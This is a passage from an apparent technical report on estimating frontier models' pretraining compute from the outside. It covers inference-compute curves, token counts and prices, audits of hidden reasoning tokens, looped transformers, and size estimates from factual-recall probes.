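The widest set of curves comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with caps of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt. They counted a curve as flat if it was gaining less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the cap.

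Many curves had no usable plateau. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, all six models flattened within 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, came closest to the hoped-for pattern, with the two oldest models levelling off early and the later ones generally continuing to improve. But the later models differ from the older ones in much more than pretraining, and their developers have not published compute figures for them.

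A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On a simulated 32-step cyberattack, both the oldest and the newest model levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest had reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the steps.

The test procedure also affects the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was correct. Raising the token budget on HLE from 64,000 to 5 million added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Feedback makes an exam question more like the problems on which Villalobos and Atkinson found that extra inference helps a lot, where every attempt can be easily checked. A suspect model tested with feedback would therefore look far better trained than a reference model tested without it.

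Forcing a model to keep thinking can lower its score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) extended reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, extra thinking changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. This happened sooner on easy problems, so the amount of thinking at which a model's score peaks depends partly on how hard the questions are.

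### How quickly the curves go out of date

In Ruiloba Portilla's data, newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and this improvement continued over successive half-years. The gain per tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend, although it fell steadily on AIME. On most of the benchmarks, models reached their best scores at increasingly high token counts. The data were too sparse to show whether the exchange rate itself was changing.

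Epoch AI reports that o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December. An investigator who used o4-mini as the reference, with α between 1.16 and 1.4, would infer that GPT-5.2 had five to six times more pretraining compute. Some of that difference may be real, but eight months of better training methods could produce the same estimate.

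Even when two models are released close together, the cause of a performance gap can be ambiguous. *Exstill* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on a software-engineering benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. The two came out about two months apart. At the same exchange rates, Opus would seem to have about three times Sonnet's pretraining compute. That is plausible for a model from Anthropic's more expensive line, but a better training recipe could also explain the gap.

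AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated each model's time horizon on hacking tasks, defined as the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. On such tasks, a reference curve would go out of date faster at high token budgets, which is another reason to give more weight to low budgets.

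Keeping the references current also takes a lot of compute. McFadyen and colleagues ran each HLE question five times under each feedback condition, with a cap of 5 million tokens per run. For 100 questions, that allows up to 2.5 billion tokens per model per condition. AISI lists predicting high-budget scores from lower-budget runs as an open problem.

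## Token counts and cost per task as evidence from deployed services

Placing a closed model on a curve of score against tokens requires knowing how many tokens it wrote, which only the provider can count directly. Customers see the provider's count, the bill and the time the answer took. These figures are the closest outsiders get to measuring a closed model's inference compute. They may also give some indication of its size, because a larger model takes more arithmetic to run.

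### What a paying customer can see

Most companies sell their models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send a prompt and get back an answer and a usage record. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reproduce the usage record for a word problem they sent to OpenAI's o4-mini. The prompt had 130 tokens. OpenAI billed 2,950 output tokens, 2,624 for reasoning that the customer never saw and 326 for the visible answer.

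Artificial Analysis adds up the cost, time and output tokens a model needs to complete its Intelligence Index, then divides each total by the number of tasks. The index is a weighted mix of tests that leans towards long tasks with many steps. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced these measures in June, the average task cost $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.25 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Two later pairs of models with equal scores show that token counts and cost are only loosely related. The September pair comes from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the November pair from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026).

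| Month | Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53 | 27,000 | $3.26 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 53 | 78,000 | $7.63 |
| November | Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines) | 20 | 152,000 | $0.59 |
| November | Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 20 | 110,000 | $3.53 |

The figures are comparable only within each pair, because Artificial Analysis keeps revising its index. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 points and cost $3.76 per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Eight days later, on a new version of the index, it scored 53 points and cost more than twice as much per task.

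ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, also publishes cost next to score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots one against the other, with a line joining each reasoning model's results at different effort levels. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and the detailed results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* give reason not to treat effort as a measure of compute. In the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098 and 35.2% with reasoning switched off for $49,791. The run without reasoning probably cost more because a model that plans badly makes more moves, and each move is another request.

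ARC Prize also ran Astra with OpenAI's features for keeping hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that these features carry over. At maximum effort, the score rose to 98.6% and the cost fell to $17,332. On the games it solved in both set-ups, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's features at the same effort level. A published token count therefore depends on the test software as well as the model, so an investigator who compares two models has to use the same software for both.

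### From tokens to arithmetic

By the usual counting rule, a task takes about 2 × N × T FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens processed. Inkling Small, an open model from the American lab Thinking Machines, has 12 billion active parameters and writes an average of 24,000 output tokens per Intelligence Index task, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. That is about 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP per task. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's active parameter count, so its FLOP per task can't be calculated the same way. Astra's 27,000 tokens would take 5.4 × 10^15 FLOP if it had 100 billion active parameters and ten times that if it had a trillion.

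T is complicated because the model also has to process its input. In a job with many steps, the software sends the whole history again at every step. Providers avoid most of the repeated work by caching, or storing the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Cached tokens need little new arithmetic and are cheaper. OpenAI discounts them by 90% for Astra. A task can use many cached tokens. Anthropic cut its price for them from $1 to $0.25 per million with Claude Fable 5.1, which saved about $1.40 per task, according to Artificial Analysis. This implies about 1.9 million cached tokens per task.

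Inkling 2 Mini, whose prices are public, shows how much input tokens can matter. Its 152,000 output tokens cost less than $0.08 at $0.50 per million, so the remaining $0.51 of the cost per task must have been for input. That would buy 3.4 million fresh input tokens or 34 million cached ones. The model has 5.4 billion active parameters, so generating the output took about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. The input would have added 3.7 × 10^16 FLOP, more than 20 times as much, if it was all fresh, but very little if nearly all of it was cached. The actual amount is somewhere in between. Artificial Analysis has reported cached tokens since June 2026, which should narrow the range, but people usually quote only output tokens.

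The factor of 2 is the most certain of the three, but it leaves out attention computation, which may not be negligible in jobs that fill most of a model's memory.

### Why price is a poor guide to size

An investigator might try running the formula backwards, using the price per token to estimate the number of active parameters, N. Combining N with a guess at the number of pretraining tokens would give an estimate of pretraining compute to compare with the developer's claim. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra, 2.5 times its price for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If price were proportional to active parameters, Astra would have 2.5 times as many as Sol.

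Prices for a single model vary by almost that much, even though the weights are the same. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches on the same chips. Larger batches make each token cheaper but make each customer wait longer. Doubleword, a company that hosts open models, sells output from Inkling, the larger sibling of Inkling Small, at $4 per million tokens in real time, $3 for customers who can wait a while, and $2 for delivery within 24 hours. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a fast mode that runs up to twice as quickly for twice the price.

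Hardware also affects prices. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same computing power could therefore serve nearly twice as much agent work, so a provider could have almost halved its price per token without changing its model.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 on the June index at $0.04 per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99. Some of that 25-fold gap may come from model size, and some may reflect how much OpenAI's customers are willing to pay. Nobody outside the companies knows their margins, so outsiders can't tell from the prices how much each factor contributes.

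The November pair allows a rough test, because both models are open. Qwen3.8 27B cost 6 times as much per task as Inkling 2 Mini but used about 2.8 times as much compute, according to Artificial Analysis' proxy (active parameters × tokens). Multiplying the firm's rounded figures gives 3.6 instead, so the proxy may count some tokens besides output. Using the 2.8 figure, cost overstated the difference in compute by a factor of about two.

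Speed matched the ratio of active parameters more closely. Inkling 2 Mini generated about 280 tokens per second and Qwen about 48, a ratio of 5.9, while the ratio of active parameters is 5. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and a provider can change a model's speed by using different chips or smaller batches, as OpenAI's fast mode shows.

### Falling token use

The number of tokens needed for a given result falls quickly from one generation to the next, and cost falls more slowly. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score eight months later with 8.6 times fewer tokens, but according to Epoch AI, cost fell only about threefold, so each token was nearly three times as expensive. If the price per token followed the number of active parameters, which is very uncertain, inference compute would also have fallen only threefold. GPT-5.2 would then be a larger model that uses more compute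 per token, and an investigator who looked only at token counts would wrongly attribute the whole 8.6-fold drop to efficiency.

Epoch AI attributes the decline partly to developers training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Another reason is distillation, in which smaller models learn from the reasoning of stronger ones, making each token cheaper. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability fell roughly 5- to 10-fold per year. It suspects that benchmarks exaggerate the trend, because distilled models do better on them than in other work. In a September article, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI fell 13-fold per year.

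The newest models continue the pattern, with exceptions. On Artificial Analysis' coding index, Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 7 points higher, though it cost about 15% more per task. But Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5. Across Fable 5.1's five effort settings, token use varies 11-fold, while the index score ranges only from 58 to 66. A token count for Fable 5.1 is therefore of little use without the effort setting.

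Low token use can have several causes. In September 2026 the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka pointed out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol, a larger model in the same family, for similar performance. Within one family, fewer tokens can indicate more pretraining. Across generations, they can equally come from better RL, distillation from a model that uses few tokens, or an architecture that does more arithmetic per token.

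### Hidden tokens and attempts to audit them

Every calculation so far assumes the provider's token count is accurate. Most large providers hide the reasoning text, partly to stop rivals from training on it, and report only its length. Customers have a financial reason to want that number checked, because the bills can be large. One run of OpenAI's o3 on an earlier ARC test used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Researchers at the University of Maryland proposed two kinds of audit in 2025.

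Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, have the provider commit to its hidden tokens before anyone asks about them. The audit works like this:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and converts every token, together with its block, into a list of numbers, using a model that the auditor has chosen. This list is the token's fingerprint.
2. The provider hashes the fingerprints, which turns each one into a short code, and then hashes the codes together in pairs until one code is left. It sends that final code to the auditor. Changing any token afterwards would change it.
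3. The customer picks some blocks at random, and the auditor requests a sample of fingerprints from them and checks that they lead to the same final code.
4. Two small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the visible answer. This step is for providers that pad the reasoning with junk.

In the tests, CoIn caught up to 94.7% of inflated answers when the provider added three fake tokens for every real one, but only about 40% when it added 10%. The networks also misjudge some honest reasoning. They correctly accepted about 88% of genuine blocks when comparing them with the answer, and 83% when comparing tokens with their block. The audit can't run unless the provider cooperates.

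Wang and colleagues' tool, PALACE, needs much less from the provider. A small language model learns from examples that include the full reasoning, then predicts the length of hidden reasoning from the prompt and answer alone. If the reported count is far from the prediction, the customer has grounds to complain. Wang and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true length, and their two best versions were correct on 62% and 64% of mathematics problems.

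Those rates are poor for checking a single bill, but an investigator cares about the total for a whole benchmark, where errors in opposite directions cancel. For the same two versions, the predicted total was off by about 7%. But the training examples came from DeepSeek's R1 and a model distilled from it, and anyone can read the reasoning of both. For a closed model, the provider would have to supply the examples and could choose misleading ones.

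A paper from May 2026 found that providers can defeat audits of this kind.

Both audits address the customer's worry that the token count is too high. In a compute check, an inflated count helps a developer that has understated its pretraining, because it makes a high score look like the result of long thinking. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, ten times more tokens are worth about 5 to 7 times more pretraining compute, so three fake tokens for every real one would hide roughly a threefold understatement. Adding 10% more tokens would hide an understatement of only 7–9%, so CoIn's weakness against small amounts of padding hardly matters here.

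If the reported count is too low, the investigator credits pretraining with points that came from thinking, overestimates the pretraining compute and may wrongly accuse the developer of understating it. Low counts are also commercially attractive because they make a model look efficient on charts like Artificial Analysis', and the provider can recover the lost revenue by charging more per token. A provider could also run several attempts in parallel, return the best one and bill only for that one.

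CoIn can't detect undercounting, because the provider decides which tokens to include, and a shortened but genuine record would pass every step. PALACE could catch some undercounts, since its prediction doesn't depend on the reported number, but Wang and colleagues present it only as a test for inflated counts. An investigator could also estimate the count by timing the answers. If a model writes visible text at 50 tokens per second and pauses for a minute before it starts, it probably generated about 3,000 hidden tokens. This estimate would be too low if the model ran several attempts in parallel, because they wouldn't lengthen the pause.

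### Recurrent depth

Even accurate token counts can be misleading if models differ in how much arithmetic they do per token. An ordinary language model runs each token through its layers once, while a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs it through some layers more than once before choosing the next token. Raschka's simplest example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. It needs about as much arithmetic per token as a model with 44 separate layers but stores roughly half the layer weights.

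Inkling 2 Mini also works this way, and its developer has published the design. In Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the lab describes running the middle layers three times for every token, so that the model reasons more per token and reaches the right answer with fewer of them. Artificial Analysis found that 12 of its 24 layers loop, and that it uses 3.1 billion different weights per text token but 5.4 billion active parameters once every pass counts. From these two numbers, the looped layers must hold about 1.15 billion weights and the rest of the active model about 1.95 billion:

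1.95 + 1.15 = 3.1
1.95 + 3 × 1.15 = 5.4

An investigator who put 3.1 billion into the inference formula would get a figure 43% too low. Six passes in place of three would raise the arithmetic per token by nearly two thirds, and the bill would show the same number of tokens. (Inkling 2 Mini still wrote 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B for the same score. That doesn't refute the lab, whose claim is about what looping adds to its own model.)

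The number of passes can vary. Raschka describes designs in which the model sets the number of loops for each token, and a 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025 whose operator sets it, for example to 8, 32 or 64. That model has four looped layers, with two ordinary layers before them and two after, so each token goes through 36 layers at 8 loops and 260 at 64. A provider running such a model could change its compute per token about sevenfold from one request to the next, and the usage record wouldn't show it.

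It is uncertain whether this applies to GPT-6 Astra. About two days before the model's release, the news outlet The Information reported that it uses recurrent depth. Raschka thinks this highly likely, but OpenAI had not confirmed it when he wrote on 9 September 2026. In its launch announcement, OpenAI made the narrower claim that Astra can solve problems "with fewer written steps". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in response to the reports that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

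Pachocki's statement limits how many layers a token passes through in sequence but not the size of each layer, so it sets no ceiling on FLOP per token. If Astra's layers were the same size as GPT-4's, each token would take at most about twice the arithmetic. The statement makes a design with hundreds of passes per token very unlikely, but as Raschka notes, it is equally compatible with looping and with an ordinary model that has twice as many layers. An investigator comparing Astra's token counts with an older model's should therefore allow for a difference in compute per token, but no outsider can say how large it is.

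Looping complicates pretraining figures in the same way, because training also sends every token through every pass. The rule of 6 × N × D works only if N counts the looped weights once per pass. For a model like Inkling 2 Mini, a developer that counted each weight only once would report 43% too little compute, possibly by mistake. That error is outside the 30% margin in the European Commission's guidelines. When N includes every pass, looping changes the relationship between compute and quality only modestly. In experiments that Raschka summarises, looped models needed an estimated 6.8–18% less training compute than ordinary ones to predict text equally well. On a trend of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that saving amounts to about one point at most.

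## Estimating a model's size from the facts it knows

An investigator needs a model's size to calculate its pretraining compute, but prices and token counts are weak evidence of size. Obscure facts offer another way to estimate it. A model can work out the answer to a competition problem, and RL can make it much better at doing so, but it can't work out the year a small museum opened. It has to guess unless its weights store that year. This is probably why newer post-training helped small models more on MATH than on MMLU-Pro. If each weight can hold only a limited amount of information, a model that knows many obscure facts must have many weights, however much RL its developer used.

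### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the limit with invented facts. They generated up to 20 million fictional people, gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained language models from scratch only on the biographies. Because the facts were random, their information content was easy to calculate. Picking one city out of 200 takes log2(200), or about 7.6 bits, and the five attributes together take about 47 bits per person. They used the share of facts a trained model got right to calculate the minimum number of bits it could be storing, then divided that by its number of parameters.

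Models of every size and shape tested stored about 2 bits per parameter if they were trained for long enough. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly 4 million of the fictional people.

Real models probably store less than 2 bits per parameter. Reaching that figure took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 100 exposures gave only 1 bit. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a label similar to a website's name in front of the useful text cut that loss to a factor of two. Two models of the same size can therefore know quite different amounts. Dividing the number of bits a closed model knows by two gives only a minimum size, which is probably far too low to be useful.

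The experiments also help settle which parameters matter for storing facts in a mixture-of-experts model. Storage capacity fell by only a factor of 1.3 in a model with 32 experts, although the model used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. If facts are stored across all the experts, recall should depend on total parameters rather than active ones.

### Li's knowledge probes

Nobody can calculate a real model's size directly from its knowledge, so the investigator has to calibrate by giving the same questions to models whose size is public. Bojie Li did this with 1,400 factual questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Li, who works at the start-up Pine AI, first published the study in April 2026 and has since revised it. The figures below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

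The questions form seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to very obscure facts. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. A model can only write questions about facts it knows, so Li took the harder ones mainly from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer-science researchers. The first tier covers facts such as the capital of Norway, the third when Hunan Normal University was founded, and the seventh which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into.

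Six reference models define the seven tiers of questions. They range from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is not public. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model in the list answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly.

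Li averaged each model's scores on the seven tiers and fitted a line to 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log10(N) + 0.242

where N is the total number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Turned round, the line gives a size for any score:

N = 10^((accuracy − 0.242) ÷ 0.159)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. Small errors in the score matter, since one extra percentage point raises the estimate by about 16%.

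Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores among the 93 models (R² = 0.91). To test how well the line predicts the size of an unfamiliar model, Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line and estimated the missing model's size. Half the estimates were within a factor of about 1.5 of the true size, and 72% were within a factor of two. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3.2 on either side of the estimate.

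Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Part of that gap may be an artefact of the narrow range of active parameters among these models, which automatically lowers R². In the first version of the study, the typical error in estimated size was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters.

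Ordinary benchmarks are worse guides to size than the probes. For the 30 models whose developers had published GPQA Diamond scores, the R² with size was 0.52 for those scores and 0.90 for the probes. The R² for MMLU-Pro was 0.69. It was 0.90 for SimpleQA, which also tests only factual recall, though only ten models had published SimpleQA scores.

Some individual estimates are far off. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score implies 1.5 trillion, 5.4 times too many. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but its score with thinking off implies only 181 billion. Someone who tested both with thinking off would conclude that Flash was eight times the size of Pro, when it is less than a fifth of the size. Li also left out of the calibration some models that refuse to answer unusually often or that post-training seems to have damaged. One of them, Hermes 4, has 405 billion parameters but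 an estimated size of 58 billion. Nobody can tell whether a closed model belongs with the 93 calibration models or with those Li left out, so the true error for closed models is probably wider than 3.2.

The choice of questions also affects the estimate. In the three hardest tiers, 43% of the questions are about computer-science researchers, so a developer that trained on an unusual amount of computer-science text would seem to have a larger model than it does.

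### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The April version estimated GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion, and these estimates spread quickly on social media. Two outside researchers, whom Li thanks in the revised paper, reran the analysis from his published code and found two problems.

In the April version of the paper, a correct answer earned a point, a refusal earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a point. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on hard tiers should be far below zero. Google's Gemma 3 4B, for example, gets 6% of the fifth tier right and 90% wrong, for a score of −84%. The paper said it kept these negative scores, but its code replaced every negative tier score with zero.

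That floor doesn't change the scores of strong models, but it raises those of small models, which makes the line flatter. The same lead in accuracy over the largest open models then corresponds to a much bigger lead in size. In the revised data, with the one-point penalty, the slope is 29.5 points per tenfold increase in size without the floor and 16.5 with it.

The two researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several people or places shared a name. Newer surveys had changed the answer to one question, which asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh.

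Dropping the floor and the faulty questions reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Kimi K2.5, which is publicly known to have about 1 trillion parameters, gives some independent support for a correction in this direction. The first version's line put it at 3.1 trillion, and the corrected line put it closer, at about 0.7 trillion. But the corrected line fits the open models less well (an R² of 0.815, down from 0.917), and its 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from about 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The two researchers took the gap between the original and corrected estimates for GPT-5.5 as a sign that the method was too sensitive to details of the scoring, and they did not offer 1.5 trillion as the answer.

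Li agreed. He said that his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, that he had known the paper was premature, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He also listed the estimates that other reasonable choices would have given. For GPT-5.5 they ranged from 1.9 trillion parameters, with the penalty and no floor, to 10.4 trillion, with no penalty and only mixture-of-experts models in the calibration.

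The revision drops the penalty, so a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero and the floor has nothing to act on. It also includes the full comparison for GPT-5.5, from which these rows come:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R² on open models | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no effect | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.935 | 4.6 trillion |
| 0.5 | no | 0.905 | 2.2 trillion |
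| 1 | yes | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion |
| 1 | no | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | no | 0.723 | 1.0 trillion |

The first and third rows fit the open models almost equally well, yet their estimates differ by a factor of two. Choosing the scoring rule with the best fit, as Li says he did in April, therefore doesn't determine the size of a model larger than those used for calibration. Only two of the calibration sizes, about 1 and 1.6 trillion parameters, reach a trillion, so an estimate of 4.7 trillion is an extrapolation under any rule.

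Li defends the rule of not penalizing wrong answers because it leaves nothing to tune. That is a good reason, but the rule isn't neutral between companies, since some companies' models guess when unsure and others refuse. With no penalty, the estimate is 2.2 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, and 0.54 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7, which often does. With a one-point penalty, the estimate for both is 1.2 trillion. Li treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

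Estimated size ratios between models from a single company are also unreliable. The April version put GPT-5.5 at 2.4 times the size of GPT-5, the reanalysis put it at 1.1 times, and the revision put it at 2.4 times again.

The faulty questions mattered much less than the scoring. Li's own audit flagged 89 of them, and removing them changed the estimates for individual frontier models by less than 5%.

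### Recall and release date

Newer models don't know noticeably more obscure facts than older models of the same size. That result held up through all of this, and it is the most useful one for checking compute claims.

Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by adding the release date to the regression of accuracy on size. Accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with no improvement. Some researchers have estimated that the size needed for a given score on reasoning benchmarks halves every three and a half months. If the same were true of obscure facts, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

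The two outside researchers tested this finding in several ways. They allowed for differences between companies and between model families, removed the thinking versions, dropped the open models that had defined the tiers, and ran everything with and without the floor. The monthly change never exceeded 0.4 points in either direction.

Reference models for a recall test therefore go out of date slowly. A year-old reference would make an honest developer's model look about 27% larger than it is at the central estimate, and about 1.8 times larger at the top of the interval. By contrast, GPQA Diamond scores in Li's comparison rise by about 2 points a month at a fixed size, or 24 points a year. On Epoch AI's older slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that yearly rise would look like a hundredfold difference in pretraining compute.

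This holds for past models, whose developers had little reason to leave facts out. A developer that expects its models to look up facts with a search tool might train them on less trivia, and they would then seem smaller than they are.

### Lower bounds from famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead uses texts that almost every large model has seen many times, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Differences in how well models remember these texts should come mostly from size. The test shows a model 4 to 24 words from one of 37 such texts, with reasoning switched off, and asks for the next word. Across 19 open models that don't use mixture of experts, the results had an R² of 0.95 with size. When Nikolić predicted each model's size from the other 18, every prediction was within a factor of two.

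For models that may be mixtures of experts, Nikolić claims only a minimum size. This is the greater of half the fitted curve's estimate and the size of the largest ordinary model that the model being estimated clearly beats. The minimum was valid for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models in the test, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of their true size. Among closed models, the minimum is 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Li's central estimate for GPT-5.4 is 1.1 trillion, about ten times that minimum. The two results are compatible, but they leave the size of GPT-5.4 very uncertain.

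### From parameters to FLOP

The usual counting rule needs active parameters, and recall indicates total ones. So the conversion takes two more numbers:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × a × P × D

Here P is the total number of parameters, a is the share that is active for each token, and D is the number of pretraining tokens.

Outsiders usually have to guess both a and D. Among the open mixture-of-experts models that Nikolić tested, one of Alibaba's uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, or 4%, and one of Baidu's uses 47 billion of 300 billion, or 16%. A range of 5–20% is reasonable for a large closed model. For tokens, 10 to 30 trillion is a fair guess, since Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 both had about 15 trillion. Suppose the probes put a model at 1 trillion parameters, with a threefold error either way:

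| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.33 trillion | 1 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Active share | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Pretraining tokens | 10 trillion | 17 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The range spans a factor of about 100, and its middle value is the EU's threshold, so this estimate would give almost no indication of which side of the threshold the model was on. The three errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent, a fairer range is about fourfold either side of the middle, which is still about 2.5 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25.

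For GPT-5.5, Li's interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters gives a range of 4.5 × 10^24 to 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP under the same assumptions. This method alone therefore can't show that GPT-5.5 used more than 10^25 FLOP, even though it appears to be among the largest models in the world. Nikolić's minimum for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an even weaker lower bound of about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model that doesn't use a mixture of experts would have used far more compute than the table suggests, because all its parameters are active.

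Better information about a and D helps a lot, and a regulator can get both by asking the provider how it calculated its compute figure. The probes then offer an outside check on what the provider reports. If the provider says the model has 200 billion parameters in total and the probes indicate a trillion, the regulator has a good reason to ask for the model's files. The mismatch isn't proof, since even with honest reporting, the probes would overestimate the size of roughly one model in twenty by a factor of more than 3.2, and the error for V4 Flash was larger still. A threefold error is also too large to distinguish a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP from one of 2 × 10^25, which differ by a factor of 2.2.

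Without access to the provider's records, an investigator can try to narrow the active share from how fast the model writes, but has no similar way to measure the token count. The token count affects recall because more training text means more exposures to each fact. Qwen3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B are the same size, but Alibaba trained its model on about six times as many tokens, and Li's line gives estimates of 26 billion parameters for Qwen and 12 billion for Olmo. Other differences between the two, such as how readily they guess, may explain part of that gap. To the extent that extra tokens do make a model look larger, the error is less serious for someone estimating compute, because training on those tokens also uses compute.

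Looped models cause an error in the other direction. Extra passes through a layer add arithmetic but no storage, so a recall test would at best count the looped weights once. For a model like Inkling 2 Mini, an investigator who estimated its size perfectly would still underestimate pretraining compute by 43%.

A developer that wants to understate its compute can also make its model look small. If the scoring doesn't penalise wrong answers, training the model to say "I don't know" more often would lower its score. Nikolić concedes that a model trained to forget famous texts would defeat the book test. Leaked questions are less of a worry here, because a model that had memorised the answers would look larger. They would help a developer that wanted to overstate its compute, so Li suggests generating fresh questions by the same procedure, which takes a few hours of computing.

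## Whether reasoning and post-training raise factual recall

Estimating a model's size from its factual recall assumes that its answers show roughly what its weights store. But RL or thinking before answering might make a model better at retrieving facts it already stores. If either effect is large, good post-training can look like extra pretraining on recall tests, as it can on reasoning benchmarks.

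### The same model with thinking on and off

Some models let the user switch reasoning on and off, so an experimenter can vary the amount of thinking without changing the stored knowledge. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking to Recall* with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks simple template questions about people, places and works. They sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode.

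Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets. The gap often widened as k grew, and in cases such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. So a model can store facts that it almost never recalls in 100 attempts without thinking. Multi-step logic doesn't explain the gain, because about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact and the more complex ones didn't benefit more. The weakest model had the largest relative gain, so an allowance for thinking measured on one model won't suit another.

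Factual recall depends on reasoning, but much less than mathematics does. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced reasoning models to skip their reasoning. The score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 60.1% to 45.2% on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and from 80.9% to 25.9% on MATH.

### How thinking helps recall

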